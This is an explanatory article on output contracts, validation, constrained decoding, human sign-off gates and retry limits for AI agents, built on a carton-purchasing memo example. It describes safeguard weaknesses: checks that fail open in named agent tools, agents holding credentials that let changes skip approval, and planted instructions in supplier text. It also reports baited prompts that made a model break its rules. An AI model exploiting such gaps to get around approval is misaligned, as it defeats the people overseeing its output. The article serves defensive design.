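# Output contracts and human sign-off for AI agents in production

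## How an agent's output is held back before release

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps, uses tools such as a search engine or a company database, and produces outputs that people or other systems act on. Organisations use agents to write reports, records, messages and code, and often hold the output until a program has run a fixed set of checks on it and a named person has approved it. The checks come from an output contract, a written, machine-checkable statement of what an output must and must not contain before anything may use it. The approval happens at a sign-off gate, a point the workflow cannot pass until an authorised person has approved that specific output.

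For example, a company might order cartons every week from one of three approved suppliers. Each Monday an agent reads the suppliers' current offers and writes a memo with a price and delivery date for each supplier, quotations from the offers with their sources, a recommendation, and up to 100 words of reasons. The company places the order after the purchasing manager reads the memo and signs it off. If nobody notices a wrong price in the memo, the company discovers the error when the invoice arrives.

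### Why the output counts as a draft

In conventional software, the code fixes what a routine does, so the rest of the program can rely on the routine without checking it again. A program can't rely on a language model in the same way. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's replies vary from run to run and that its input can steer them. In the carton example, a supplier could plant an instruction to the model in the text of an offer. The study also traced where model outputs go in 40 popular open-source agentic systems. It found that 48% of the outputs can determine what the program does next or run as code, and that 73% of those never reach a person. The study excluded systems that only produce text, so these shares may not apply to memos, but they give an idea of how much programs do with a model's reply before anyone has looked at it.

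In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) describe a large industrial software organisation where an agent drafts the documents that record how the company's systems fit together, and people approve them. They treat the agent's output as a first draft because the same inputs may yield a different document next time. They had the agent regenerate 13 existing documents and scored the results before anyone corrected them. The drafts averaged 89% of the maximum score, against 58% for older hand-written documents, though a language model did the scoring and the new drafts had better templates and richer source material. Seven of the 13 drafts scored zero for references to requirement tickets because the agent had no access to the issue tracker, leaving a person to add them. Eleven of the 13 practitioners the researchers interviewed rejected agent output that no human had reviewed.

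### From draft to release

At first, the agent can do little more than propose. It can read the three offers and write a document, but it cannot send mail or place an order. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) applies the same division to model validation, where agents write proposed claims, requests and tests but never severity ratings, approvals or closures. Its demonstration contract gives the agent one tool that only reads and one that only proposes, although the accompanying software does not yet enforce the contract.

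The finished draft goes to staging, a holding area that nobody downstream reads from. Microsoft (2026), in a somewhat promotional account of the approval gate as a design pattern, uses staging so that reviewers don't have to keep up with the agent, and stores the source material separately in unalterable form. Staging can be as simple as two folders. In the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, files move from a drafts folder to a deliverables folder only after a human has confirmed a checklist. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Object Validation*, proposes a stricter version with five states: building, validated, frozen, verified and published. Outsiders can use only published packages, and any change after freezing sends the whole package back to building. Without a rule like this, a price in a memo could change after the memo passed its checks and before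 it went out.

In the pre-flight check, a program runs every check in the contract on the staged draft. For the memo, it would confirm that all three suppliers appear, that each has a price and a date, that every quotation has a source, and that the reasons stay within 100 words. At the company that Klatt and colleagues studied, the check blocks any document whose element names do not match a shared catalogue, and it looks for unfilled placeholders. The reviewer can then concentrate on whether the content is plausible and the reasoning sound. However, that company's quality controls are themselves written instructions that a model interprets, so their strictness depends on the model.

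When a check breaks or returns no result, a pipeline can either block the output, which is called failing closed, or let it through, which is called failing open. *Agentic AI Orchestration Framework for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) describes a design for supply-chain agents that fails closed by stopping the work when a step has an unresolved input.

A draft that fails the check can go back to the agent for regeneration, usually with a note on what was wrong, or be escalated to a person. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a small regeneration loop inside an agent. When a check flags a message that would change data, the program discards the message without executing it and asks the model again, with feedback attached. After two discarded proposals, the third goes through unchecked, so that the check can never block the agent permanently. This deliberate choice to fail open may suit a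 setting where a stuck agent does more harm than a bad step, but it is the wrong rule for a memo that commits money. If a draft of such a memo keeps failing, it should go to a person and stay unpublished.

A draft that passes goes to the reviewer. In Microsoft's pattern, the reviewer can approve it, edit and then approve it, or reject it with feedback, and a draft that waits too long moves to a backup approver. Microsoft says "a human confirms it in one click", which describes the act of approval more than the review. The handbook's checklist requires the reviewer to confirm, among other things, that the document answers its intended question, that someone tested its commands and links, and that someone opened and read the rendered file. Klatt and colleagues' company requires two signatures, one from the authoring architect and one from the chief architect or the system's owner. In the supply-chain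 design, a person approves the plan before execution and the decision before publication. If the person rejects the decision, the work goes back with a reason code. A bad output that gets past a check or a reviewer is called a false accept.

A separate component releases the agent's output. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Thatikonda (2026) calls the line between advice and action the "commit boundary". Only an executor with its own narrowly limited account may cross it, and the agent holds no production credentials.

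*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest reason for separating an agent from the credential that releases its output. Before agents, the person who approved a change to a shared code base typically also held the credential used to make it. An agent process may now hold that credential while the reviewer looks at the change somewhere else, so the change can go in without approval. The paper's design gives the credential to an adapter outside the agent. The adapter acts only when it finds a valid approval record: a stored decision that names the exact output, the evidence shown, the reviewer and the policy in force. The evidence for the design comes from synthetic workflows and replayed past decisions, so its performance in live use is not yet known. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor could also bypass the adapter because, as the paper concedes,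 they typically run commands with the user's own credentials within reach.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) requires that no script, notebook or second agent bypass the approval conditions by taking another path to the same resource. A technical failure must not count as approval either. In the model-validation workflow, an item stays pending when the attempt to write a result back fails.

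### Testing, filtering and log review

The gate deals with one output at a time and does not depend on how good the model is in general. People sometimes confuse it with testing before deployment, in which testers run the model on sample tasks and report how often it succeeds. Weng and colleagues note that such testing only samples a model's behaviour and cannot establish it. The results help a company decide whether to use the agent at all, but the purchasing manager cannot tell from a 98% success rate whether this Monday's memo is one of the other 2%.

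Filters for harmful text and output contracts both check single outputs, so they are easy to confuse. A filter checks for content that is unwelcome almost anywhere, such as abuse or instructions for making weapons. A memo that misplaces a decimal point in a supplier's price would pass the filter. A contract can include a filter, but most of its clauses concern the particular job.

Log review cannot hold back an output because it happens after release, though it is useful for finding out who did what and whether the checks need changing. Bindschaedler and colleagues give the example of a log entry recording that "Alice approved" without identifying which version she approved, under which policy, or how the work reached her. They argue that even a perfect log describes past events and does not authorise the next one.

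### Contracts, preflight and the second signature

Software engineers have used the word "contract" in this sense for decades. *Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) explains it with a Paris courier. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kg and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. In a program, the client's obligations become preconditions, which must hold before a routine runs, and the courier's become postconditions, which the routine guarantees when it finishes. A broken precondition is therefore a bug in the calling code, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. Similarly, the agent is at fault if it has the right offers and leaves out a supplier, but if someone gives it last month's offers, that person is at fault.

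Meyer, however, argued against testing the same condition twice, because redundant tests add complexity and complexity causes bugs. He thought precise contracts made such tests unnecessary. That works when a programmer can write the routine so that it satisfies its contract. Weng and colleagues observe that a model call's postcondition never holds by construction, but only where the surrounding program checks it. Agent pipelines therefore need the checks Meyer hoped to avoid, even though they have borrowed his vocabulary.

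According to O'Reilly's *Preflight and Proofing*, Chuck Weger coined the printing term "preflight" at a conference in San Francisco in 1990, after the list of actions that pilots go through before take-off. He meant that a file was ready for output and would not crash the print processor. PIworld's *Preflight Success* explains that a job that passes moves on, and a job that fails waits until someone has corrected the problem. The same rule applies to an agent's output. Printers also make a proof, a single-copy prototype, because a file can be technically faultless and still show the product in the wrong colour. The purchasing manager's reading of the memo serves the same purpose as the proof.

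Requiring a second person to approve an action is a practice that comes from banking. In a draft framework on internal controls, published by the Bank for International Settlements in the late 1990s, supervisors reported that inadequate separation of duties was typically one of the major causes when poor controls led to large losses. One dangerous combination they listed was making the same person responsible for both approving a disbursement of funds and making it. The practice of separating these duties is often called "maker-checker" or "four eyes". The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* requires banks to use "four eyes", along with dual control of assets and double signatures. When an agent is the maker, the rule works only if the agent cannot also act as the checker, so it matters greatly who holds the credential.

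### What the company wants from the memo

The company's aim is to place each week's order with the approved supplier that can deliver the cartons by the day it needs them at the lowest total cost. Suppose it needs 2,000 cartons by Friday and receives these offers:

| Supplier | Price per carton | Delivery charge | Total | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1.10 | none | €2,200 | Wednesday |
| B | €1.02 | €240 | €2,280 | Thursday |
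| C | €0.98 | none | €1,960 | following Monday |

The order should go to A. C is cheapest but too late, and B looks cheaper than A only until someone adds the delivery charge. For the memo to serve the company's aim, several things have to be true of it:

- The prices and dates match the suppliers' current offers, for the same quantity and on the same terms.
- The quotations appear in the offers and keep the meaning they had there.
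- The memo includes whatever counts against the supplier it recommends.
- The recommendation follows from the comparison, and the reasons given are the ones that decided it.
- The purchasing manager can see from the memo alone why someone might choose differently.

Only some of this is easy to write into a contract. A memo that recommends B because of its price per carton could have every required field, accurate quotations and 80 well-written words of reasons. Meyer considered it a merit of contracts that they protect the contractor from blame for anything outside the stated scope. But the company needs the cartons by Friday at the lowest total cost, even if nobody wrote that down. The hardest case for this arrangement is a misdirected output, which meets its contract and looks acceptable but serves a goal other than the one its owner set.

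## What an output contract states and how it is enforced

An output contract, such as the one for the carton memo, can include five kinds of clause, listed here from easiest to hardest to check: structure, allowed values, agreement with a source record, business rules and meaning.

### The memo's contract

Structure and allowed values fit into a schema, a formal list of the fields an output must have and what each field may contain. In simplified notation, the memo's schema could look like this:

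```
offers             exactly three entries, one per supplier
  supplier         A, B or C
  unit_price       number from 0.50 to 2.00 (euros)
  delivery_charge  number from 0 to 500 (euros)
  arrival          date
  quotation        text, at most 200 characters
  source           identifier of a stored offer
reasons            text, at most 100 words
recommendation     A, B, C or none
no other fields
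```

The remaining clauses need more than a list of fields. Suppose the suppliers enter their prices, charges and dates in an online form and attach a letter with their terms. The company then has a record to compare the memo with, and the contract can add these rules:

- Every price, charge and date equals the one in the supplier's form, and every quotation appears word for word in the supplier's letter.
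- The recommended supplier delivers by the deadline, and the order costs no more than €2,500.
- The reasons support the recommendation and include whatever counts against it.

Each draft below is based on the three offers described earlier. It passes the checks in the rows above it and fails the check in its own row.

| Kind of clause | Draft that fails | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Leaves out supplier C | The schema |
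| Allowed values | Gives B's price as €10.20 per carton | The schema |
| Source record | Gives B's price as €1.20 instead of €1.02 | The suppliers' forms |
| Business rule | Recommends C, which delivers the following Monday | The order's deadline |
| Meaning | Recommends B as "cheapest in time" and ignores its €240 delivery charge | A judgement about what the reasons leave out |

A programmer could catch the last draft by adding a rule that the recommended supplier must have the lowest total cost among those that deliver in time. People often think of such a rule only after a draft has gone wrong. Once the rules fully determine the choice, the program might as well pick the supplier and leave the agent to write the explanation.

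An opinion piece from O'Reilly on securing agents gives a similar contract for a procurement agent. It allows invoices of up to $50,000 from approved vendors and requires a person's approval above $10,000. When the agent proposes to approve an invoice for $1.2 million, the program discards the proposal and notifies someone. The program can do this only because the proposal arrives as named fields. If the agent wrote "please approve the Acme invoice", another model would have to interpret it and could also get it wrong. The piece also recommends checking the amount against the company's own records rather than the figure in the email requesting payment. The memo needs the same kind of check. If a draft wrongly says that C delivers on Friday, the deadline rule passes it unless the program has first compared the date with C's form.

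In the AI Engineer talk *Every Solo Agent Builder Eventually Reinvents a Worse Version of CI/CD* (2026), Sumaiya Shrabony shows how little a structure check covers. She runs an agent pipeline that writes online content, and she staged three drafts that looked complete. One used generic marketing language, another claimed a 37% reduction in rework with no source, and the third reused an old opening. With only the structure check in place, the pipeline marked the generic and unsourced drafts as ready to publish. Separate checks on voice, sources and duplicates blocked all three. She planted the defects herself, so the demonstration doesn't show how often they occur. The source check caught an empty verification log, but a log that listed an irrelevant source might well have passed.

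### Enforcement during generation and afterwards

A program can enforce a schema while the model is writing or test the draft once it is finished. The method used during writing is constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the schema:

1. Before generation starts, a piece of software called a grammar engine turns the schema into rules about which text can follow which.
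2. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it knows.
3. The engine works out which tokens could continue a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero.
4. It scales the remaining probabilities up so that they add up to one, and the program draws the next token from them.

The mask divides each allowed token's original probability, *p*, by *Z*, the total probability of all allowed tokens. Suppose the model has reached the recommendation field and gives supplier A a probability of 0.4, B 0.3 and C 0.1, with the other 0.2 going to phrases such as "either A or B". *Z* is then 0.8, and the new probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.125 for C. The answer will now fit the field, but the mask hasn't helped the model choose between suppliers, because A is still only a third more likely than B.

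Constrained decoding guarantees the form of an output, with some gaps. The engine only ensures that the text so far could still become a valid output. A draft cut off by its length limit therefore usually fails, as *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) explains. In *STAGE* (2026), a study of turning source texts into JSON, a common format for structured data, the engine could not express 6.2% of the schemas. The study also found that the grammar improved the structure of a small model's output but not the accuracy of its values. Training the model for the task raised value accuracy by 22 percentage points.

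Slow generation used to be a common complaint, but it matters less now for simple schemas. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) predicted that a JSON constraint would at least halve the number of tokens a server produces per second, but measured a slowdown of only 1.05 to 1.27 times on a current engine. Complicated grammars can still slow generation much more. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding* found that generation with the grammar of a Python-like programming language took seven to nine times as long on a leading engine. The paper's own compression method reduced this to about 1.3 times.

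Validation tests the finished draft. A program splits the text into fields, compares them with the schema, looks up the suppliers' forms and applies the business rules. It can test anything that code can compute, and a draft that passes has every property the checks correctly test for. But validation can't guarantee that the model will ever produce a draft that passes, and each failure wastes a whole generation. It makes sense to use constrained decoding for the format and validation for everything, including the format again in case generation stopped early.

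*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a validation layer designed at Snap. When an agent's output violates its schema, the runtime either repairs the format or has the agent try again. The paper's example is a code-review agent that must not simply answer "The code looks fine to me!" But the schema it prints has two fields, a link and a review, and both accept any text, so the agent could still pass validation with that sentence in the review field.

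### Whether format limits harm reasoning

Critics of strict formats argue that a model reasons less well when it also has to follow a format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found good evidence for this in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They gave six such models mathematics problems, science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for answers in free text or in one of four formats. Across 144 combinations of model, task, format and decoding method, the format significantly lowered accuracy in 72 and raised it in 4. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking tokens to enforce the format lowered it by another 1.6.

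Three of the four commercial models tested lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only asked for a format. But when a grammar enforced XML, one of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points of accuracy in mathematics because it filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation.

Other studies also report losses that depend heavily on the model. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found that enforcing JSON helped weaker models but cut the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a large model, from 92.5% to 35.0%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns mainly about models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, which can spend much of their effort on formatting. The risk is a "wrong answer, valid schema", which no format check would catch. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Banerjee and others that restricting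 a model to a finite set of outputs, with no room for intermediate reasoning, shrinks the range of problems it can solve.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) argues that masking is blamed for effects that the prompt causes. Its proof holds the prompt, the format and the model's reasoning fixed, considers only the final answer, and assumes that the constraint allows the correct answer. Let *P* be the probability that the model writes the correct answer without a mask. With the mask, the engine divides the probability of each token in that answer by *Z*, the total probability of the tokens allowed at that step. The probability of the correct answer is then *P* divided by the product of the *Z*s. Since no *Z* exceeds one, the result cannot be lower than *P*.

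In experiments on open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, masking matched or beat free decoding whenever the prompt and format were the same. The gains were most consistent, and reached 17.4%, when the constraint also contained information about the answer. In one task, for example, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint allowed exactly four letters. Constraints on the reasoning were less reliable. Making the model begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

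*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found that output format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, though the paper's own results show that a format can be harmless for strong models and severely harmful for weaker ones. Lee and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Raspanti and others in which grammar constraints made models better at translating text into logic.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues also found that models often did worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned freely, and both groups attributed this mainly to the prompt. Part of the remaining disagreement may come from scoring. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from badly formatted replies to measure reasoning alone. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it, which favours masking. Their scoring is closer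 to what a company needs if its software has to read the memo, while Lee's is a better measure of whether the comparison of suppliers got worse.

Both groups suggest letting the model reason before it fills in the form. When Lee and colleagues had the models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second pass, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2, but this used roughly twice as many tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), by some of the same researchers as *Constrained Decoding*, describes a method that applies the constraint only after the model finishes reasoning freely. All the outputs had a valid format, and the method used only 5 to 20 extra tokens. The carton agent could compare the offers in working notes before it starts on the memo. Much of its job is copying figures, and Lee and colleagues expect that format constraints may harm simple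 extraction less than the hard problems they tested.

### How narrow to make the contract

A narrow contract has few fields, uses closed lists instead of open text where possible, allows only the declared keys and keeps free text short. Each limit leaves less for the checks and the reviewer to cover. With a closed list, no program has to interpret an answer such as "probably B, unless the terms change". The ban on extra keys stops the agent from adding a field such as "urgent: yes" that a later program might act on. A 100-word limit on reasons leaves less room for unsupported claims than two pages would. Narrowing can also help the model. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that a grammar built from the specific schema worked significantly better than a general JSON grammar, which worked better than free decoding.

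But a narrow contract can exclude the right answer. If no supplier can deliver by Friday and the recommendation field allows only A, B or C, constrained decoding forces the agent to recommend a supplier that will be late. The memo's schema therefore includes "none" as an option.

The price range has a similar problem. Suppose a paper shortage raises A's price to €2.10 per carton. If the program applies the range as a mask, the agent has to write a false price below €2.00. If validation checks the range instead, the correct memo fails and someone finds out that the limit is out of date. Limits that a true value might exceed therefore belong in validation.

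A narrow contract also loses information that nobody planned for. B's letter may say that its price holds only for orders placed by noon, and the memo has no field for that. The agent could include the deadline in the reasons, or the company could add a short remarks field that only the purchasing manager reads, not any program. The remarks would be harder to check than the rest of the memo, and a supplier could try to get its own message into them. These drawbacks may be acceptable in a memo that a person reads before anything happens, since the remarks would let the manager know about the noon deadline.

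### Three strengths of the same clause

A clause in the contract may still have little force. Weng and colleagues distinguish three levels of enforcement. A prompt-only constraint is a request to the model that no code checks. With a code-checked constraint, the program tests the output and rejects or repairs a violation. The agent cannot violate a capability-bound constraint because it lacks the means to do so.

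Take the clause that the prices in the memo must match the suppliers' forms:

- **Prompt-only:** the instructions tell the agent to copy each price exactly. The clause fails if the agent misreads a digit or follows a planted instruction in a supplier's letter.
- **Code-checked:** the program compares each price with the form and blocks the memo if they differ. This fails only if the check has a bug.
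- **Capability-bound:** the agent no longer writes the prices. It supplies the quotations, the reasons and the recommendation, and the program fills in the price table from the forms.

In the last version, the agent cannot put a wrong price in the table, but it could still include one in the reasons. The program could prevent this by forbidding digits there, but then the agent couldn't state how much cheaper A is. It is easy to overlook a second place where the same error can appear, and so to think a clause is stronger than it is.

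The strongest form of enforcement is not available for every clause. No program can fill in good reasons from a form, so the clause on meaning remains a request to the agent, and a reviewer has to check the result. Many clauses that code could check are also left as requests. One example is TradingAgents, a financial agent in Weng and colleagues' audit of 40 agent systems. Its prompt asks for at most eight indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

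### When the check itself breaks

Even when code checks a clause, enforcement depends on what the program does if the check can't finish. Suppose the database with the suppliers' forms is down. If the program fails open, the memo goes to the purchasing manager with unverified prices, and she may assume they were checked. If it fails closed, the memo waits, and the order might be late. The company can reduce these risks by sending the case to a person with a note that the price check did not run.

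Programs often fail open by accident. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional safety feature that asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a policy. The model should answer allow, deny or ask the user. Weng and colleagues found that the code also allows the action when the reply is empty or unreadable, or when the request fails. Five of the function's six paths allow the action. Two later safeguards would block the action if the check reported an error, but the function has already turned every error into an ordinary "allow".

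STORM, a research-writing system, prompts a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. A safer rule would accept one exact form of approval and treat any other reply as a failure.

A check enforces a contract only if something acts on its verdict. In Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers, the policy check denied a click in every test run, but the code that performs the click never read the decision. A check that only writes a warning doesn't enforce the contract either, and Shrabony calls it "a suggestion" in her talk for AI Engineer.

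### An investment-briefing agent with a contract

In *From Prompts to Contracts*, Ahn and Kim (2026) built an agent around these ideas. It answers questions about 25 listed companies in five Korean corporate groups, including Samsung and Hyundai Motor. An earlier prototype relied mostly on prompts. In the new version, a layer of ordinary code, which they call a harness, controls what the model is given and checks what it writes. Ahn and Kim tried to measure what this code adds.

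The harness turns statements from registered sources, such as company filings, into 113 approved claims, each with a source and a company attached. One claim gives Samsung Electronics' 2024 revenue as 300.9 trillion won. When a question arrives, code identifies the company and selects a few claims, and the model puts them into words. The answer must open with an interpretation, followed by supporting signals, risks, links and follow-up questions. It must not contain internal identifiers or advice to buy or sell. If the model's answer is invalid or never arrives, the harness builds one from the claims with a template, without using a model.

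The basic test had 30 scenarios, with five company questions and one comparison for each group. All 30 passed, and all 109 required references led to an approved claim. But the template wrote these answers, so the result shows that the code works as intended and doesn't measure how well a model would do. Ahn and Kim then broke one valid answer in seven ways, such as by removing a claim or replacing a link with an invalid address. The right check caught each fault. Each check was tested on only one obvious fault, so the test shows that every check can fire but not whether it would catch subtler errors.

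Ahn and Kim next had three commercial models write the answers, running every scenario three times with each model, for a total of 270 runs. The checks on the audit record, leaks, links, follow-up questions and investment advice passed every time. The parts that depended on the model's writing did less well. The model's first answer was valid in 234 runs, and only 198 runs passed every check in the end. The others had problems such as missing claims or missing parts of the answer. Ahn and Kim describe these shortfalls as caught and recorded, but that doesn't mean the faulty answers were withheld from the reader.

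The last experiment compared three ways of enforcing the rules. All three used Claude Sonnet 4 and ran the same 40 scenarios, again three times each. Ten scenarios were meant to induce the model to break the rules. Five of these asked outright for a buy or sell recommendation with a target price, and five asked for the agent's internal records. In the prompt-only version, the model received the full set of rules and its answer went straight to the reader. The guardrail version added a filter that could pass, edit or refuse an answer but had no fallback template.

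| Version | Violations that reached the reader | Ordinary questions refused | Bait questions blocked | Runs with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 of 120 |
| Prompt-only | 30 | 0 | 0 | 120 of 120 |
| Added guardrail | 0 | 4 | 28 | 88 of 120 |

The model broke the rules in all 30 baited runs even though its prompt forbade it, but the harness let none of these violations through. In the 90 ordinary runs, the model broke none of these rules, even without the harness. The clean record on investment advice and leaks in the earlier 270 runs is therefore less impressive, because those runs contained no bait and the model might have behaved well anyway.

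The comparison with the guardrail is weaker evidence for the harness. Ahn and Kim count every blocked run as a loss of usefulness, including the 28 in which someone had asked for something the agent must not give. Many companies would be happy with a refusal in those cases. The guardrail's four refusals of ordinary questions did make it less useful, but with so few cases the difference from the harness was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). The guardrail was also Ahn and Kim's own stand-in for commercial products. Given the same template as the harness, it could have replaced blocked answers too, so the gap in usefulness may come mostly from the template. Ahn and Kim did not set out to test whether the 113 claims were correct or whether the briefings were any good as investment analysis.

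## Regenerating a failed output instead of publishing it

Suppose the agent's carton memo gives supplier B's price as €1.20, but the price on B's form is €1.02. The pre-flight check blocks the memo, but the company still needs cartons by Friday. The company can ask the agent for a new draft, with or without the error message attached, let a program correct the price, or hand the memo to a person.

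### Four responses to a failed check

To get a fresh draft, the program discards the failed memo and gives the agent the same instructions and offers again. A model's replies vary from run to run, so this often gets rid of an occasional slip such as a misread digit. It won't help if the fault has a lasting cause, like a badly scanned letter. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) classes this kind of resampling separately from methods in which the model reflects on its mistakes.

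The program can also send the model a list of its validation errors. The code in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) does this and gives the model up to three more tries. Its default temperature is zero, at which a model nearly always picks the most likely next token, so without the error list the second draft would probably look much like the first.

A program can repair an output without the model. Replacing €1.20 with €1.02 from B's form is quick and exact, but other parts of the memo may depend on the wrong price. If the memo's reasons include the statement that A costs less per carton than B, the repair makes that statement false. The repaired memo should go through every check again, though a price check still won't detect the false statement. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes a related point: filters that alter an action instead of rejecting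 it block only the violations that their designers' model can predict. Format repair also can't fix many faults. In *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026), a study of circuits designed by language models, only three of GPT-4o mini's circuits (2%) broke the schema. Correct syntax doesn't fix faults in how the parts fit together, such as a missing ground connection.

A person should take over when no accurate draft could pass, for example because A's price has risen above the contract's outdated limit. Any regenerated memo that passed would then be false.

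The program therefore needs to identify the kind of failure. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe a pattern called "Critique and Repair", in which fixed rules classify the fault, pass a description of it to the model and limit the number of tries. Their catalogue also distinguishes between a failed call to the model, a reply in the wrong format, an unclear judgement and a question the rules can't settle. The code in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* makes one of these distinctions by stopping at once if the call to the model fails and retrying only when a draft is invalid.

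### Apache Airflow's review loop

Apache Airflow is an open-source program for scheduling and running data workflows. Its review loop regenerates an agent's output at the request of a person, not an automatic check. Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* describes these steps:

1. The agent produces an output. Airflow stores it and pauses the task.
2. The reviewer opens a chat page, reads the output and chooses to approve it, reject it or request changes.
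3. If she approves, the task passes the output to the next step of the workflow.
4. If she rejects it, the task fails and passes nothing on.
5. If she requests changes, she writes down what is wrong. The agent produces a new output with her feedback, and the task waits for her again.

By default, the reviewer sees at most five outputs. She can request changes to the first four, but she has to approve or reject the fifth. If she requests changes to the fifth, the task fails without calling the model again. An optional timeout covers all the rounds, including the time the agent spends on new drafts. Both limits fail closed, so the workflow never receives an unapproved output.

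Airflow can also rerun failed tasks automatically, and it counts a rejection as a failure. If the task has retries left, Airflow drops the earlier feedback, asks the model for a new first output and restarts the review. The limits apply to each run separately, so with three retries and a limit of five, a reviewer could face 20 outputs. A company that wants a rejection to be final has to turn off retries for that task.

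Other failures, such as a timeout or a broken tool, don't have to waste the reviewer's work. Recent versions of Airflow have an option called durable execution, which stores each of her requests for changes with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the output she read. A rerun applies her old feedback only if the output is the same. Otherwise, Airflow requests a new review from that round on.

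The reviewer can also answer from a general page of pending actions, which doesn't show the output, so she could approve a draft there without reading it. A company that relies on the approval would have to tell its reviewers to use the chat page.

Apache Airflow's older page, *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review For Agentic Operators*, describes a version that kept a worker process busy for the whole review. The current version releases the worker while the task waits, so companies have less reason to rush the reviewer with a short timeout.

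### What more tries do to quality

Allowing more tries lets more tasks end with a published output, whoever does the checking, but it doesn't make an accepted draft on a given task any more likely to be good.

Suppose a draft is good with probability *g*. A good draft passes the check with probability *a*, and a bad one passes with probability *b*, which is the rate of false accepts. Each try then has three possible results:

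- A good draft passes, with probability *ga*.
- A bad draft passes, with probability (1 − *g*)*b*.
- The draft fails, and the agent tries again.

If the tries are independent, these probabilities are the same on every try. Let *f* be the probability that a draft fails. The chance that try number *n* publishes a bad draft is then *f* to the power *n* − 1, times (1 − *g*)*b*. For a good draft it is the same power of *f*, times *ga*. The power of *f* cancels when we compare the two, so an accepted draft is bad with probability

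```
bad share = (1 − g)b / (ga + (1 − g)b)
```

The formula does not include the number of tries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same result for a program that collects several accepted drafts and picks one at random. The chance of success is the chance that at least one draft passes times the share of accepted drafts that are good, and more tries raise only the chance that at least one passes.

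Both *g* and *b* matter a lot. If the check never passes a bad draft, *b* is zero and so is the bad share, however poor the agent is. *Maximizing LLM Utility* describes a robot that stacks blocks using plans from GPT-4. A symbolic validator approves a plan only if it obeys the rules and reaches the goal, so the robot never carries out an invalid one. Format checks come close to this, which may be why retries work well for them. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 workshop paper by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, which found that checking and retrying could handle more real-world JSON schemas than constrained decoding alone. That result is about whether the output fits the schema, not whether its content is right.

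### Why the mix gets worse

The formula covers one task, but a company has many, and an average success rate doesn't show that some are much harder than others. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The actual figure is 61%, because 44 of the 128 problems are so hard that the model almost never solves them.

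An example with invented numbers shows what this does to published outputs. Let *a* be 0.95 and *b* be 0.1. The company has 1,000 easy tasks, on which the agent's drafts are good 90% of the time, and 1,000 hard ones, on which they are good 5% of the time. By the formula, 1.2% of accepted drafts are bad on the easy tasks and 67% on the hard ones. These two shares never change, but the mix does:

| Tries allowed | Outputs published | Good | Bad | Bad share |
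|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,008 | 903 | 105 | 10% |
| 3 | 1,367 | 1,109 | 258 | 19% |
| 10 | 1,785 | 1,250 | 535 | 30% |
| Unlimited | 2,000 | 1,322 | 678 | 34% |

With one try, the check blocks most of the hard tasks, so 865 easy tasks get published and only about 143 hard ones. Nearly all the easy tasks are finished after the second try. From then on, almost every draft is for a hard task, and the agent keeps trying until a draft passes. Two times out of three, the draft that passes is bad.

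So the best limit depends on how much harm a bad output does. If a bad output does as much harm as a good one does good, the company in the example should allow two tries, because the third adds more bad outputs than good ones. If a bad output does four times as much harm, it should allow only one. This ignores the cost of running the model, which would be a reason to stop even earlier.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in real programs. They had models write solutions to short programming tasks, at least 200 per task and model on one benchmark and 50 on another. The benchmarks' original tests served as the check, and a larger hidden set of tests showed which accepted solutions were correct. One task asked for only the positive numbers in a list. One solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because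 the original tests contained only whole numbers.

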